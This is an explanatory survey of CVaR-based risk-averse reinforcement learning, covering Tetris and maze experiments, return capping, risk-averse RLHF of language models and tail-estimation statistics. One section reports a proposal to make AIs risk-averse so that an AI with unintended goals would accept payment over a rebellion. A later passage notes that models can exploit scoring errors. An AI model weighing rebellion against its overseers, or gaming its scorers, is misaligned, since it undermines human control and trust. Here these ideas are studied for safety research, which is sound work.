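Ordinary policy gradients also subtract a number from each return to reduce random variation, and any constant works. For CVaR, the number must be the quantile, because changing the policy also changes which episodes belong to the tail. Adding 1,000 to every return in the example and subtracting nothing would make all five weights positive, so the update would make the worst behaviour more likely. Tamar and colleagues showed that leaving out the quantile can cause an arbitrarily large error. When the quantile is included, the bias in the estimated gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and under certain conditions the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

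The researchers tested the algorithm on Tetris, in which falling pieces stack up and full rows disappear. Clearing one, two, three or four rows at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points. A player who waits to clear four rows together can score more, but the stack grows in the meantime. Starting from the same partly trained policy, the researchers trained one version for the average score and another for CVaR at α = 0.05, with 1,000 games per update. The CVaR version scored lower on average but higher in its worst games. It was less likely to leave deep gaps between columns, which can earn many points once filled but raise the stack.

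At α = 0.01 with 200 games per update, the tail contains only two games. Tamar and colleagues then used importance sampling, drawing difficult games more often and reducing their weights to compensate, and training converged more than twice as fast.

### Blindness to success

Discarding the best episodes wastes data and can stop learning altogether. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) named this problem "blindness to success" and illustrated it with a maze. An agent earns 16 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, for up to 32 steps. The short route crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes. The guard takes a random number of points, averaging 32, so crossing the zone reduces the return by 6.4 points on average. The short route has the higher average return, but the long route around the zone has the better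 CVaR at α = 0.05.

The standard CVaR policy gradient never learned the long route. In some batches, the agent took it in as many as half of the episodes, but none of these was among the worst 5%. In the worst episodes of most updates, the agent wandered without meeting the guard or finding the goal. These episodes all had a return of −32, so the quantile q was also −32. Every difference Gᵢ − q was therefore zero, and the policy stopped changing. Ordinary training does not have this problem because a successful episode has an above-average return, so training makes the actions in it more likely.

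Greenberg and colleagues also calculated how unlikely the algorithm is to escape. If a share β of episodes have the same lowest return, with β larger than α, the probability of escape within n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

For β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and batches of 400 episodes, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches lower this bound further, because escape depends on a batch with unusually few of the worst episodes. Starting from a policy trained to maximize average return does not help in the maze either, because that policy has already converged on the short route.

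The fix has two parts. Training begins with α = 1, which gives the ordinary average, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of the updates. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions lead to bad results, such as a guard who is often present and charges a lot, and makes those conditions more frequent. The agent learned the long route only when training used both parts. With only the gradual change in α, it learned the short route, and with only the sampler, training stalled as before.

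In a simulated driving game, the agent followed an erratic driver who made an emergency stop in about 4% of episodes. At α = 0.01, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The agent trained this way kept a safer distance and avoided the rare accidents that occurred after ordinary training. The standard CVaR policy gradient produced a worse CVaR than ordinary training, even though it was designed to optimize CVaR and ordinary training was not. The combined method requires some control over the training conditions, which is easier to get in a simulator than on a road.

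### Capping returns

A simpler way to keep the good episodes is to limit how much they count. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) trains on every episode but replaces any return G above a cap C with C, so the objective is the average of min(G, C). If the cap is 10, episodes that return 12 and 500 both count as 10. The policy can still learn from them that reaching 10 is possible, but returns above 10 don't increase the objective any further.

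Mead and colleagues proved that maximizing the average return, with each episode's return capped at C, leads to the policy with the best CVaR if C is that policy's own α-quantile. The worst fraction α of episodes contributes at most α times the best achievable CVaR to this average, and the remaining episodes contribute at most (1 − α) times C. The policy with the best CVaR reaches both limits, so no policy can do better. Nobody knows the correct cap in advance, so the algorithm moves it a little towards the current policy's quantile after each update and keeps it at or above a preset minimum.

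In one of their tests, a simulated car chose a route across a map. The time each stretch of road takes is random, with a 40% chance of the low value and a 30% chance each of the medium and high values. The last two columns below can be calculated from the others and apply to a single stretch.

| Road type | Low | Medium | High | Average | CVaR (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 | 8 |
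| Street | 4 | 5 | 11 | 6.4 | 11 |
| Main road | 2 | 4 | 13 | 5.9 | 13 |
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 18 | 6.4 | 18 |

Main roads have the lowest average cost and lanes have the lowest CVaR. Whole-run and step-by-step risk also differ here. Over three stretches of highway, the step-by-step CVaR is 3 × 18 = 54, but the whole-run CVaR is 46.6 because all three stretches are slow in only 2.7% of trips.

The car earned 80 points for reaching its destination and had at most 32 moves. Mead and colleagues compared return capping with the standard CVaR policy gradient and with a stronger version based on PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each update. They trained each method at α = 0.05 for about 400,000 moves, with eight separate runs. The standard method took much longer to converge. The PPO version performed about as well as return capping in six runs but never learned to reach the destination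 in the other two. The main graph leaves out those two runs, which an appendix shows make the PPO version's average substantially worse. The experiment supports return capping as the more reliable training method, but it provides little evidence about the safety of real vehicles because the simulation has no other traffic and no collisions.

The differences were larger in a harder version of the guarded maze. All six runs with return capping learned the long route. With the PPO version, two runs learned the long route, one learned the short route and three never reached the goal. None of the six standard runs reached the goal.

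The choice of minimum cap can decide whether training succeeds. In the maze, starting from the theoretically correct cap gave worse results than starting lower, because with a high cap the agent settled on the short route before finding the long one. In a simulated spacecraft landing, a minimum cap based on a very cautious policy did not work consistently. The researchers had to use the CVaR of a policy trained for the average instead, which took another 400,000 steps to find. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) also tries to get more from each batch, by adding a gradient for the quantile to the one for CVaR, and its experiments show a significant gain in sample efficiency.

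### Keeping a running total

Policy gradients learn from complete episodes, so they can use whole-run CVaR directly. Many other algorithms use dynamic programming, which starts at the last decision and moves backwards, recording how good each state is. This works for averages, but whole-run CVaR cannot be calculated by taking the CVaR at each step, as the example of the hazardous state above showed.

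Bäuerle and Ott found a solution in 2011. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula turns the problem into choosing a threshold η and minimising the average amount by which the episode return falls short of it. The system can track its distance from the threshold by keeping a running total of its rewards, and it needs no other information about the past. Dynamic programming can then solve the problem for a fixed threshold, with a separate search for the best threshold. In the hazardous state, such a system compares an average shortfall of 20 from gambling with 30 from paying, and keeps to its original plan.

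The best action can depend on the running total. An agent well above its threshold can accept a small gamble, but the same gamble could push an agent in the same position with a lower total below the threshold. Muni and colleagues point out that most CVaR policy-gradient methods consider only policies that depend on the current state. Tamar and colleagues used such policies in Tetris and still obtained sensible behaviour, while Mead and colleagues included the total.

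Since a running total can take any value, calculations that include it can be slow. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the tail fraction instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. At the start of a run it equals α, and it changes as the system learns which state it is in. In the hazardous state, for example, it would rise from 0.2 to 1. Several later algorithms used the idea, and researchers applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. Researchers generally believed that the method would find the best policy if the program divided the range from 0 to 1 finely enough.

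*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) used a small example to disprove the belief that the method of Chow and colleagues always finds the best achievable CVaR. A system starts in one of two equally likely states. In state A it can take a sure reward of 0, or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and gains 100 with probability 0.6. In state B it always receives 10. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the reward is 0 if the system takes the sure reward in state A and −14 if it gambles, so the best achievable value is 0. The method of Chow and colleagues gives 4, which no policy can achieve.

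CVaR is a fixed policy's lowest expected reward over all permitted reweightings of the outcomes. The faulty method gets the order wrong by fixing the reweighting first and then choosing the best action for it. Gambling looks attractive if all the weight falls on state A, because its average reward is 40, but playing safe looks better if less of the weight falls there. A real policy has to use the same rule for every reweighting. The method still gives the right CVaR for a given policy, which may be why the error went unnoticed. It fails when used to find a policy, however fine the grid. Hau and colleagues' result does not affect methods that track the running total.

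A practical weakness of those methods is that the system receives a learning signal only at the end of the episode, when the final shortfall is known. Muni and colleagues spread the signal over the whole episode by rewarding each step for how much it reduces the shortfall. Suppose the threshold is 10 and an episode has rewards of 4, 3, 5 and −4.

| Step | Reward | Running total | Shortfall below 10 | Signal in the 2011 method | Redistributed signal |
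|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 8 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The redistributed signals add up to 8, which is the initial shortfall of 10 minus the final shortfall of 2. Since the initial shortfall is the same for every policy, maximising this sum also minimises the final shortfall. Without discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, the signals are the same per-step rewards that Mead and colleagues use with a cap of 10, although the two groups derived them differently.

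Muni and colleagues prove that, with discounting, repeated updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point. The 2011 version guarantees this only from a narrow class of starting points, and among bounded functions its only solution is zero everywhere, so it cannot rank actions. One training run of the new method also gives policies for every value of α. In practice the program must round the running total to a grid, and the resulting error depends on how coarse the grid is.

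### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning can use every episode without choosing α in advance. Ordinary value-based algorithms predict the average return from each action. The methods that Dabney and colleagues published in 2018 instead train a network to predict quantiles of the return, such as the levels it falls below in 5%, 10% and 15% of cases. The agent averages the lowest quantiles to estimate each action's CVaR, then takes the action with the best estimate. Other researchers have since used distributional methods for robotic grasping and four-legged walking.

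Predicting the distribution well is not enough to optimise whole-run CVaR, though. The agent usually applies the same α to the remaining return at every step and ignores what it has already gained or lost. In the hazardous state it would therefore give up 30 to avoid the gamble, which is the wrong choice for the worst 20% of runs. Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policies are optimal for neither whole-run nor step-by-step risk. Distributional methods published in 2025 and 2026 address this by adding the running total to the state. Greenberg and colleagues found that distributional methods can also suffer from blindness to success.

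### Risk aversion as the agent's own preference

All these methods use CVaR to score outcomes on behalf of a designer. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, instead concerns the AI's own preferences. It proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, so that they would choose a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. This is meant to protect people from an AI that has acquired goals its developers did not intend. The recommended utility function is 1 − e^(−aw), the exponential utility that Howard and Matheson used, where w is the AI's wealth and a sets its risk aversion. With a = 0.01, an AI that thought a rebellion had a 50% chance of success, and that people had a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it, would cooperate for about $394, however much it stood to gain by rebelling. The main objection is that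 valuable work, such as running a company or solving hard research problems, requires taking risks with resources, so a risk-averse AI might be much less useful. Supporters reply that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources, and that developers could design its pay to encourage worthwhile risks on their behalf, as investment firms do with traders' bonuses. Forethought accepts that payment would not restrain an AI that was almost certain a rebellion would succeed, but argues that developers could first make deals with less powerful AIs and use their help to make later ones safe.

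## Fine-tuning language models on their worst outputs

Standard RLHF trains a language model to score well on average. Safe RLHF, a variant published in 2023, adds a limit on harm. It scores outputs with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and trains the policy to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below the limit.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still occasionally do great harm. Cost models can give safe answers negative scores, which cancel out the positive scores of harmful ones. If 99 of 100 answers have a cost of −1 and the other has a cost of 100, the average cost is 0.01, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1, but the worst 5% of answers average 19.2. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) raised this objection to Safe RLHF in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and proposed training on CVaR instead.

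### Risk-Averse RLHF

Their method, Risk-Averse RLHF, treats each answer as an episode. The return is the answer's score minus the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. To avoid blindness to success, the method introduces risk aversion gradually, as Greenberg and colleagues did in their maze:

1. Start from a model that has already been through fine-tuning on acceptable text, such as positive reviews, so that some good answers appear from the outset.
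2. In each round, draw a batch of prompts, generate one answer to each and score the answers with a fixed reward model.
3. For the first 30 rounds, update the model on the whole batch.
4. After that, discard the highest-scoring answers, dropping more of them as training goes on, until only the lowest-scoring fraction α remains.
5. Train on that fraction for the remaining rounds.

On a film-review task, Chaudhary and colleagues used batches of 128, an α of 0.4 and 194 rounds. With these settings, the number of answers used in each round stays at 128 for 30 rounds, then falls by about one every two rounds until it reaches 52 in round 185. The model trains on its target tail for only the last ten rounds, about 5% of the total.

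The update also differs from the CVaR policy gradient in the previous section, which never gives an episode a positive weight. Risk-Averse RLHF uses PPO, which compares each answer's return with a second network's prediction. An answer in the bottom 40% can have a higher return than predicted, and training then makes that answer more likely. This may well help, because the model can learn from its better answers to difficult prompts, but the procedure only approximates CVaR optimisation.

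### Results with GPT-2 and GPT-J

Most of the tests used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with 117 million parameters. In the first task, the model received the opening of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone. In the other two, it had to continue Wikipedia discussion comments or passages of web text without being toxic. An existing classifier scored the text in each task and also supplied the reward during training.

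The table gives the average scores on the hardest prompts, with the standard deviation over three training runs. Higher is better.

| Task | Starting model | RLHF | Risk-Averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| Web text | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The improvement is largest on film reviews, but it is also the least certain there. The gap of 0.72 is only about twice its standard error, with three runs on each side. The gaps on the toxicity tasks are smaller but several times the variation between runs.

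The improvement came with a small loss of fluency. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, so lower is better. On positive film reviews, it was 44.3 after ordinary RLHF and 47.4 after the risk-averse version. A smaller α strengthened both effects. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score over 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

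With the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, the score on the hardest film-review prompts was −1.51 after RLHF and −1.11 after Risk-Averse RLHF, while perplexity went from 22.1 to 23.0. These results come from one run of each method, and a 24-hour limit on computer time restricted training to 70% of the data.

With GPT-J, Risk-Averse RLHF also had a higher average over all prompts than ordinary RLHF (1.24 against 1.01). This is surprising because ordinary RLHF optimises the average, and if it did so perfectly, no other method could score higher. The model may learn more per update from difficult prompts. The risk-averse model may also have drifted further from its starting point, as its higher perplexity suggests. Both methods had the same target for drift, but the risk-averse one measured it only on the answers it kept. Either way, the experiment does not show the trade-off between average and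 tail performance that CVaR normally implies.

One sample output shows how little the film-review score captures. The prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at the words "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", and the text scores 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the answer from ordinary RLHF. The continuation is positive, but it contradicts the rest of the review. Chaudhary and colleagues note that they did not test question answering, which is closer to how people use chatbots, and that results may differ in other subject areas and languages.

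### Worst prompts and worst answers

A language model can fail because a prompt is difficult or because it happens to answer an ordinary prompt badly, so the "worst 10%" can mean several things. Suppose a failure has a loss of 10 and any other answer has a loss of 0. Model A always fails on one tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. Model B fails one tenth of the time on every prompt.

| Measure at α = 0.1 | Model A | Model B |
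|---|---|---|
| Average cost of all answers | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 10% of all answers, taken together | 10 | 10 |
| Worst 10% of answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 1 | 10 |
| Average answer to the worst 10% of prompts | 10 | 1 |

The two models fail equally often and score the same on the first two measures. The third measure strongly favours A and the fourth strongly favours B. Neither of these is simply correct, because someone who finds one of the bad prompts for A can obtain a harmful answer every time, whereas B will occasionally harm a user who asked something innocent.

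Risk-Averse RLHF mixes two of these definitions. In training, it uses the lowest returns in a batch of different prompts, as in the second row of the table. Its test resembles the fourth row because it averages over responses to very negative prompts. For film reviews, these are prompts the classifier scored at −2.5 or lower. A model that responded well to angry reviews but sometimes gave nasty responses to friendly ones would get a good score on this test.

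In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the definition in the third row. They generate many answers to each prompt, take the worst fraction α of that prompt's answers, and average the results over prompts. They describe Risk-Averse RLHF as having the same objective, although it pools the prompts during training. CVaRs from different studies are therefore not comparable, even at the same α.

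### One model for many values of α

A small α may suit a system that gives medical advice, while a larger one may suit creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less useful. Risk-Averse RLHF needs a separate model for each value of α. Liu and colleagues instead train one model that takes α as an input, so an operator can choose the level of caution when using it.

The training objective is a version of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for returns instead of losses, where G is the return of an answer, again after the penalty for drift. The threshold η depends on the prompt and on α, so a second, small network learns to predict it from both. Training raises the predicted threshold if fewer than a fraction α of the answers fall below it, and lowers it if more do.

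Each answer then has a weight of −max(η − G, 0)/α in the language model's update, apart from a constant and a drift-penalty term. When the threshold η is accurate, these are the weights of the CVaR policy gradient, so the method stays closer to CVaR than Risk-Averse RLHF does.

The researchers tried three ways of supplying α. Writing it into the prompt in words worked worst. Adjusting the model's final layer worked better, and adjusting its attention layers, which relate words to one another, worked slightly better than that. In the attention version, a small network turns α into five weights that blend five sets of small parameter changes. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

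Training used α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with 32 answers to each prompt. Testing used the values in between, with 64 answers to each prompt, so at α = 0.2 the score is the average of the worst 13. The main model was Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. The tasks covered film reviews, web text and safety. The safety task included 19 categories of harm and used a cost model for scoring, with the sign reversed so that higher scores are better.

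| Model | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 | Toxicity, α = 0.2 | Toxicity, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Trained for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Trained for the α of the test | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 | −0.104 | −0.079 |
| One model with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.105 | −0.083 |

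The first three rows are versions of Risk-Averse RLHF. The adjustable model in the last row comes very close to models trained separately for each test level. On the safety task at α = 0.2, it scores 8.54 against 8.58, well within the standard deviation of about 0.2 across five training runs. A model trained for α = 0.9 scores much lower on the same test, at 5.57.

The setting also affects the model's behaviour. Raising the input α from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the safety score, always measured on the worst fifth of answers, from 8.55 to 6.12. The original model scored 0.98 when only asked to limit harm in its worst 20% of answers, which was better than its usual −2.83 but far below any of the trained models.

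It is less clear that anyone needs the adjustment. In principle, training for a small α should lower scores at larger values of α when the tail is wide. On film reviews at α = 0.8, the model trained for 0.1 scores 0.79 and the one trained for 0.9 scores 0.89. But these scores are probabilities with standard deviations of about 0.25, so the difference could be due to chance. On the other two tasks, the model trained for 0.1 does at least as well at α = 0.8 as the model trained for 0.9. A developer could train one fixed model at 0.1 and lose almost nothing on the safety or toxicity scores. The argument for a larger α depends on helpfulness and variety, which these scores do not measure.

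Liu and colleagues repeated the tests with Pythia-2.8B, and the safety task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and report the same pattern, but the figures are surprisingly regular. For the original model, the prompted model and the five models trained for fixed values of α, Pythia-2.8B scores higher than Pythia-70M by exactly 0.05 on every safety score, 0.01 on every film-review score and 0.005 on every toxicity score. These scores give 84 matching differences. The Llama scores for the same seven models are all between 0.11 and 0.13 higher than those for Pythia-70M. Separate training runs with random variation would not normally differ by such uniform amounts. Until someone explains or repeats these results, they add little independent support.

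The researchers also proved that the adjustable model's extra error at a value of α left out of training is at most 2Lh, where h is the largest gap between neighbouring training values and L limits how quickly the results can change with α. But L is inversely proportional to the smallest α in the range. Lowering that minimum from 0.1 to 0.001 would make L a hundred times larger, so the training values would have to be a hundred times closer together for the same guarantee.

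Liu and colleagues say that no field that uses CVaR has a generally accepted procedure for choosing α. They also warn that a user could raise α to make a model less cautious, and recommend that operators in areas such as medicine restrict α to a tested range and record the values chosen.

### Comparing whole distributions

A developer who is unsure which α to use might prefer a model whose costs are lower across the whole distribution. One distribution of costs is better than another in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if it is at least as low at every quantile, such as the median and the 90th percentile. Every spectral risk measure then assigns it a risk no higher than the other's. However, the condition is demanding, and in many pairs of models neither would dominate the other.

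Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, built a training method on a relaxed version, called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It keeps the two scoring models of Safe RLHF but replaces the limit on average cost with

∫₀¹ w(q) max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

For both the reference model and the new one, Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of the model's answers do not exceed. The difference between the two is the improvement at that quantile, w(q) is the weight on that improvement, and κ is the total improvement required. The weights work as in a spectral risk measure, and CVaR puts weight only on the highest quantiles. The answers to all prompts form a single distribution, as in the second row of the earlier table.

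The formula ignores any quantile at which the new model is worse, so the constraint is weaker than its name suggests. Suppose the reference model has four equally likely costs of −10, −10, 0 and 20, and the new model has costs of −30, −30, −20 and 60. The first three costs improve by 20 each, and the increase in the last counts as zero. With equal weights, the total is 60/4 = 15, which passes the paper's threshold of 10 even though the worst cost has tripled. Safe RLHF, with a limit set 10 below the reference model's average of 0, would have rejected the new model because its average cost is −5.

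More generally, with equal weights, every policy that meets the corresponding limit on average cost also satisfies the RAD constraint, but some policies that satisfy RAD exceed the limit. Putting more weight on the tail reduces the problem, and a version that counts only the worst quarter of outcomes would reject the new model in the example. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure improves by κ if no quantile gets worse, and observe that such worsening usually shrinks towards zero as training proceeds.

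To make the constraint usable in training, they calculated a smoothed version of it with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on a public dataset in which people had judged helpfulness and harm separately. They compared several weightings with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models throughout and training each three times.

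The table shows the results of two tests. The first measures the share of answers that the cost model classed as safe. The second compares answers with those from Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two answers was less harmful, and the table gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses. Power and exponential weights rise smoothly towards the worst answers.

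| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38 / 22 / 40 |
| RAD, VaR | 88% ± 10 | 40 / 29 / 32 |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 29 / 47 / 25 |
| RAD, power weights | 96% ± 1 | 30 / 49 / 21 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% ± 1 | 28 / 52 / 20 |

Before reinforcement learning, 55% of the answers were safe, so most of the improvement came from having any safety constraint. RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, as the constraint might suggest. VaR, which uses a single quantile, gave the lowest share of safe answers and the most variable results.

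CVaR produced the highest share of safe answers and a lower cost in the tail than Safe RLHF, but its average cost was higher and the reward model more often rated its answers less helpful. The theory predicts this trade-off. On HarmBench, CVaR's lead of 29% to 25% is smaller than the variation between runs, about seven points for each figure.

Smoothly rising weights look better overall. With power weights, the model won 30% of the HarmBench comparisons and lost 21%, figures that varied by only two or three points, and it was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Like a mixture of CVaR and the average, these weights emphasise the tail without ignoring the other answers. The experiment supports giving bad outputs extra weight in training, but it does not show that CVaR is the best way to do this.

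### Preference pairs and reasoning problems

Some developers avoid a separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation, which trains directly on preference pairs to raise the probability of the answer people preferred relative to the one they rejected. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) adds a step-by-step risk measure, with each word fragment as a step. It measures drift from the starting model rather than harm, so a low figure does not by itself mean that the answers are safe. Step-by-step CVaR also becomes more extreme with every step, as the previous section explained, and an answer may have hundreds of steps.

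Risk measures can also help teach a skill. *RiskPO* (2025) trains models on reasoning problems whose answers a program can check. It gives extra weight to the lower part of the score distribution so that training does not concentrate on problems the model can already solve. Each answer is either right or wrong, which leaves little of a distribution for one problem, so the method groups several problems and uses their combined score. The paper reports better results in mathematics and coding than the usual training on averages. The tail here consists of hard problems rather than dangerous outputs, so the gains are evidence about learning, not safety.

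### Small models, automatic scores and wide tails

University groups carried out the three main safety studies, and their main results come from models with 70 million to three billion parameters. No major AI company appears to have reported using CVaR to fine-tune a deployed frontier model. A company might do so without publishing it, but there is no public evidence of how these methods affect a large model that has already had extensive safety training.

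All three studies also rely on automatic scores, and their main measurements use the same scoring models as the training. A model can exploit errors in these scores, so a better score need not mean better answers. Training on the tail adds another problem, because the lowest-scoring answers include good ones that the scorer misjudged, just as the tail of an image dataset includes mislabelled photographs. To guard against scoring errors, two of the studies use a separate language model as a judge. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the judge's verdicts broadly matched the main scores, though models trained separately for α = 0.2 won 56% of their comparisons with the adjustable model on the safety task. None of the studies asked people to rate the answers, but Liu and colleagues suggest having people score a set of answers to each prompt and then averaging the lowest scores.

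The tails used in training are also wide. Risk-Averse RLHF used an α of 0.4 for film reviews and 0.2 for Wikipedia comments, and the adjustable model never trained with an α below 0.1. At α = 0.1, CVaR can multiply the influence of a rare failure by at most ten, so a harmful answer that occurs once in a million responses counts as if it occurred once in 100,000.

Such an answer would seldom appear in training anyway. The film-review runs with GPT-2 generated about 25,000 answers each, so a one-in-a-million failure had a 2.5% chance of occurring in a given run. Liu and colleagues generated about 2.6 million answers per run, enough to expect two or three such failures. That estimate may be too high, because at each step their program chose only among the most likely word fragments that together made up 90% of the probability. Some very unlikely answers could therefore never appear in training,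 although they might appear in use if an operator removed that restriction.

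## Estimating the tail from limited tests

Testing, like training, produces few examples of rare failures. An evaluator has to estimate a system's CVaR from a limited number of runs, usually by averaging the largest αn of the n losses. With 1,000 tests and α = 1%, that average uses only ten losses, and the other 990 do little more than show where the tail begins.

### Error and the size of the tail

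By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, CVaR is the average of VaR + max(L − VaR, 0)/α over all outcomes. In a large sample, the standard error of the estimate, which is its typical distance from the true value, is therefore about

(standard deviation of max(L − VaR, 0)) / (α√n)

The table applies this to 1,000 tests of a system whose losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, a common model in which larger losses become steadily rarer.

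| Tail fraction α | Observations in the tail | True CVaR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary average) | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 100 | 3.30 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 50 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 10 | 5.61 | 0.45 |

The standard error at α = 1% is about fourteen times that of the ordinary average. It is roughly proportional to 1/√(αn), so an evaluator who divides α by ten needs about ten times as many tests to keep the same standard error. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a bound of this form for losses between 0 and 1. By contrast, the guarantee from Curi and colleagues requires a hundred times as much data for the same change in α.

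VaR is easier to estimate than CVaR because it depends on where the tail begins and not on how far it extends. For the exponential losses at α = 1%, the standard error from 1,000 tests is 7% of VaR and 8% of CVaR. If the losses instead have a heavy tail, with P(L > x) = x^(−2.5) for x above 1, the standard errors rise to 13% and 31%, and CVaR needs about six times as many tests as VaR for equal precision. Yamai and Yoshiba, economists at the Bank of Japan, found the same pattern for financial losses. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives limits on the error of VaR that hold for a tail of any shape, but its limits for CVaR hold only if the tail is not heavy.

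### Failures that never appear in the tests

When the worst outcomes are very rare, even these standard errors are too small. If the system in the table also had a catastrophic failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a loss of 1,000,000, that failure would add 0.00001 × 1,000,000/0.01 = 1,000 to CVaR at α = 1%, raising it from about 6 to about 1,006. But the chance that 1,000 tests contain no such failure is 0.99999^1000, or 99%.

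Nearly every evaluator would therefore report a CVaR of about 6, with a small standard error. The remaining 1% would have a catastrophe among their ten tail observations and report a CVaR of about 100,000. These estimates are right on average, but none is close to the true value. Resampling the data, a common way to calculate error bars, doesn't reveal the problem because a resample can't contain a failure that the original sample lacks.

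If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could be as high as 0.3%, which is 300 times the rate in the example. If each failure costs 1,000,000, a rate of 0.3% would add 300,000 to CVaR. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. These tests must be independent, so a thousand paraphrases of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand separate questions.

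Such rates matter because people use language models on a large scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous response to one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably miss it, but it would occur about a hundred times in ten billion uses. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by simulating realistic use, but this method also loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

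### Guarantees for a finished model

An evaluator can allow for sampling error by reporting an upper limit on the risk instead of a single estimate. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, showed how to do this for CVaR, VaR and any other weighted average of quantiles. Their limits are distribution-free, meaning that they hold whatever the shape of the loss distribution. The inputs are a set of test losses, a confidence level and the largest loss possible. The procedure has four steps:

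1. Sort the n test losses from smallest to largest.
2. For each rank, calculate a minimum share of all future cases that will have a loss no larger than the one at that rank. These shares depend only on the rank, n and the confidence level.
3. Construct the worst distribution that these shares allow, and place all the probability left over at the largest possible loss.
4. Calculate the risk measure for this distribution and report it as the upper limit.

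Snell and colleagues used the method to choose settings for a program that detects objects in photographs, with losses between 0 and 1 and a confidence level of 95%. For each measure, the table shows the lowest upper limit from any of the methods they compared and the actual risk on new photographs.

| Measure | Upper limit | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| VaR | 0.166 | 0.132 |
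| CVaR | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The upper limit on CVaR is twice the actual figure, while the other two limits are much closer to theirs. One of the older methods gave an upper limit of 1.0 for CVaR, which is useless because no loss can be higher. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also criticises the approach for tending to overestimate risk.

Some of this caution is unavoidable. Even if 1,000 tests all show zero loss, up to 0.3% of future cases could still have the largest possible loss. At α = 1%, the upper limit on CVaR is then about 0.3 if losses cannot exceed 1, and about 300,000 if they can reach 1,000,000. The method cannot give a finite limit without a maximum loss, which is hard to state for AI catastrophes.

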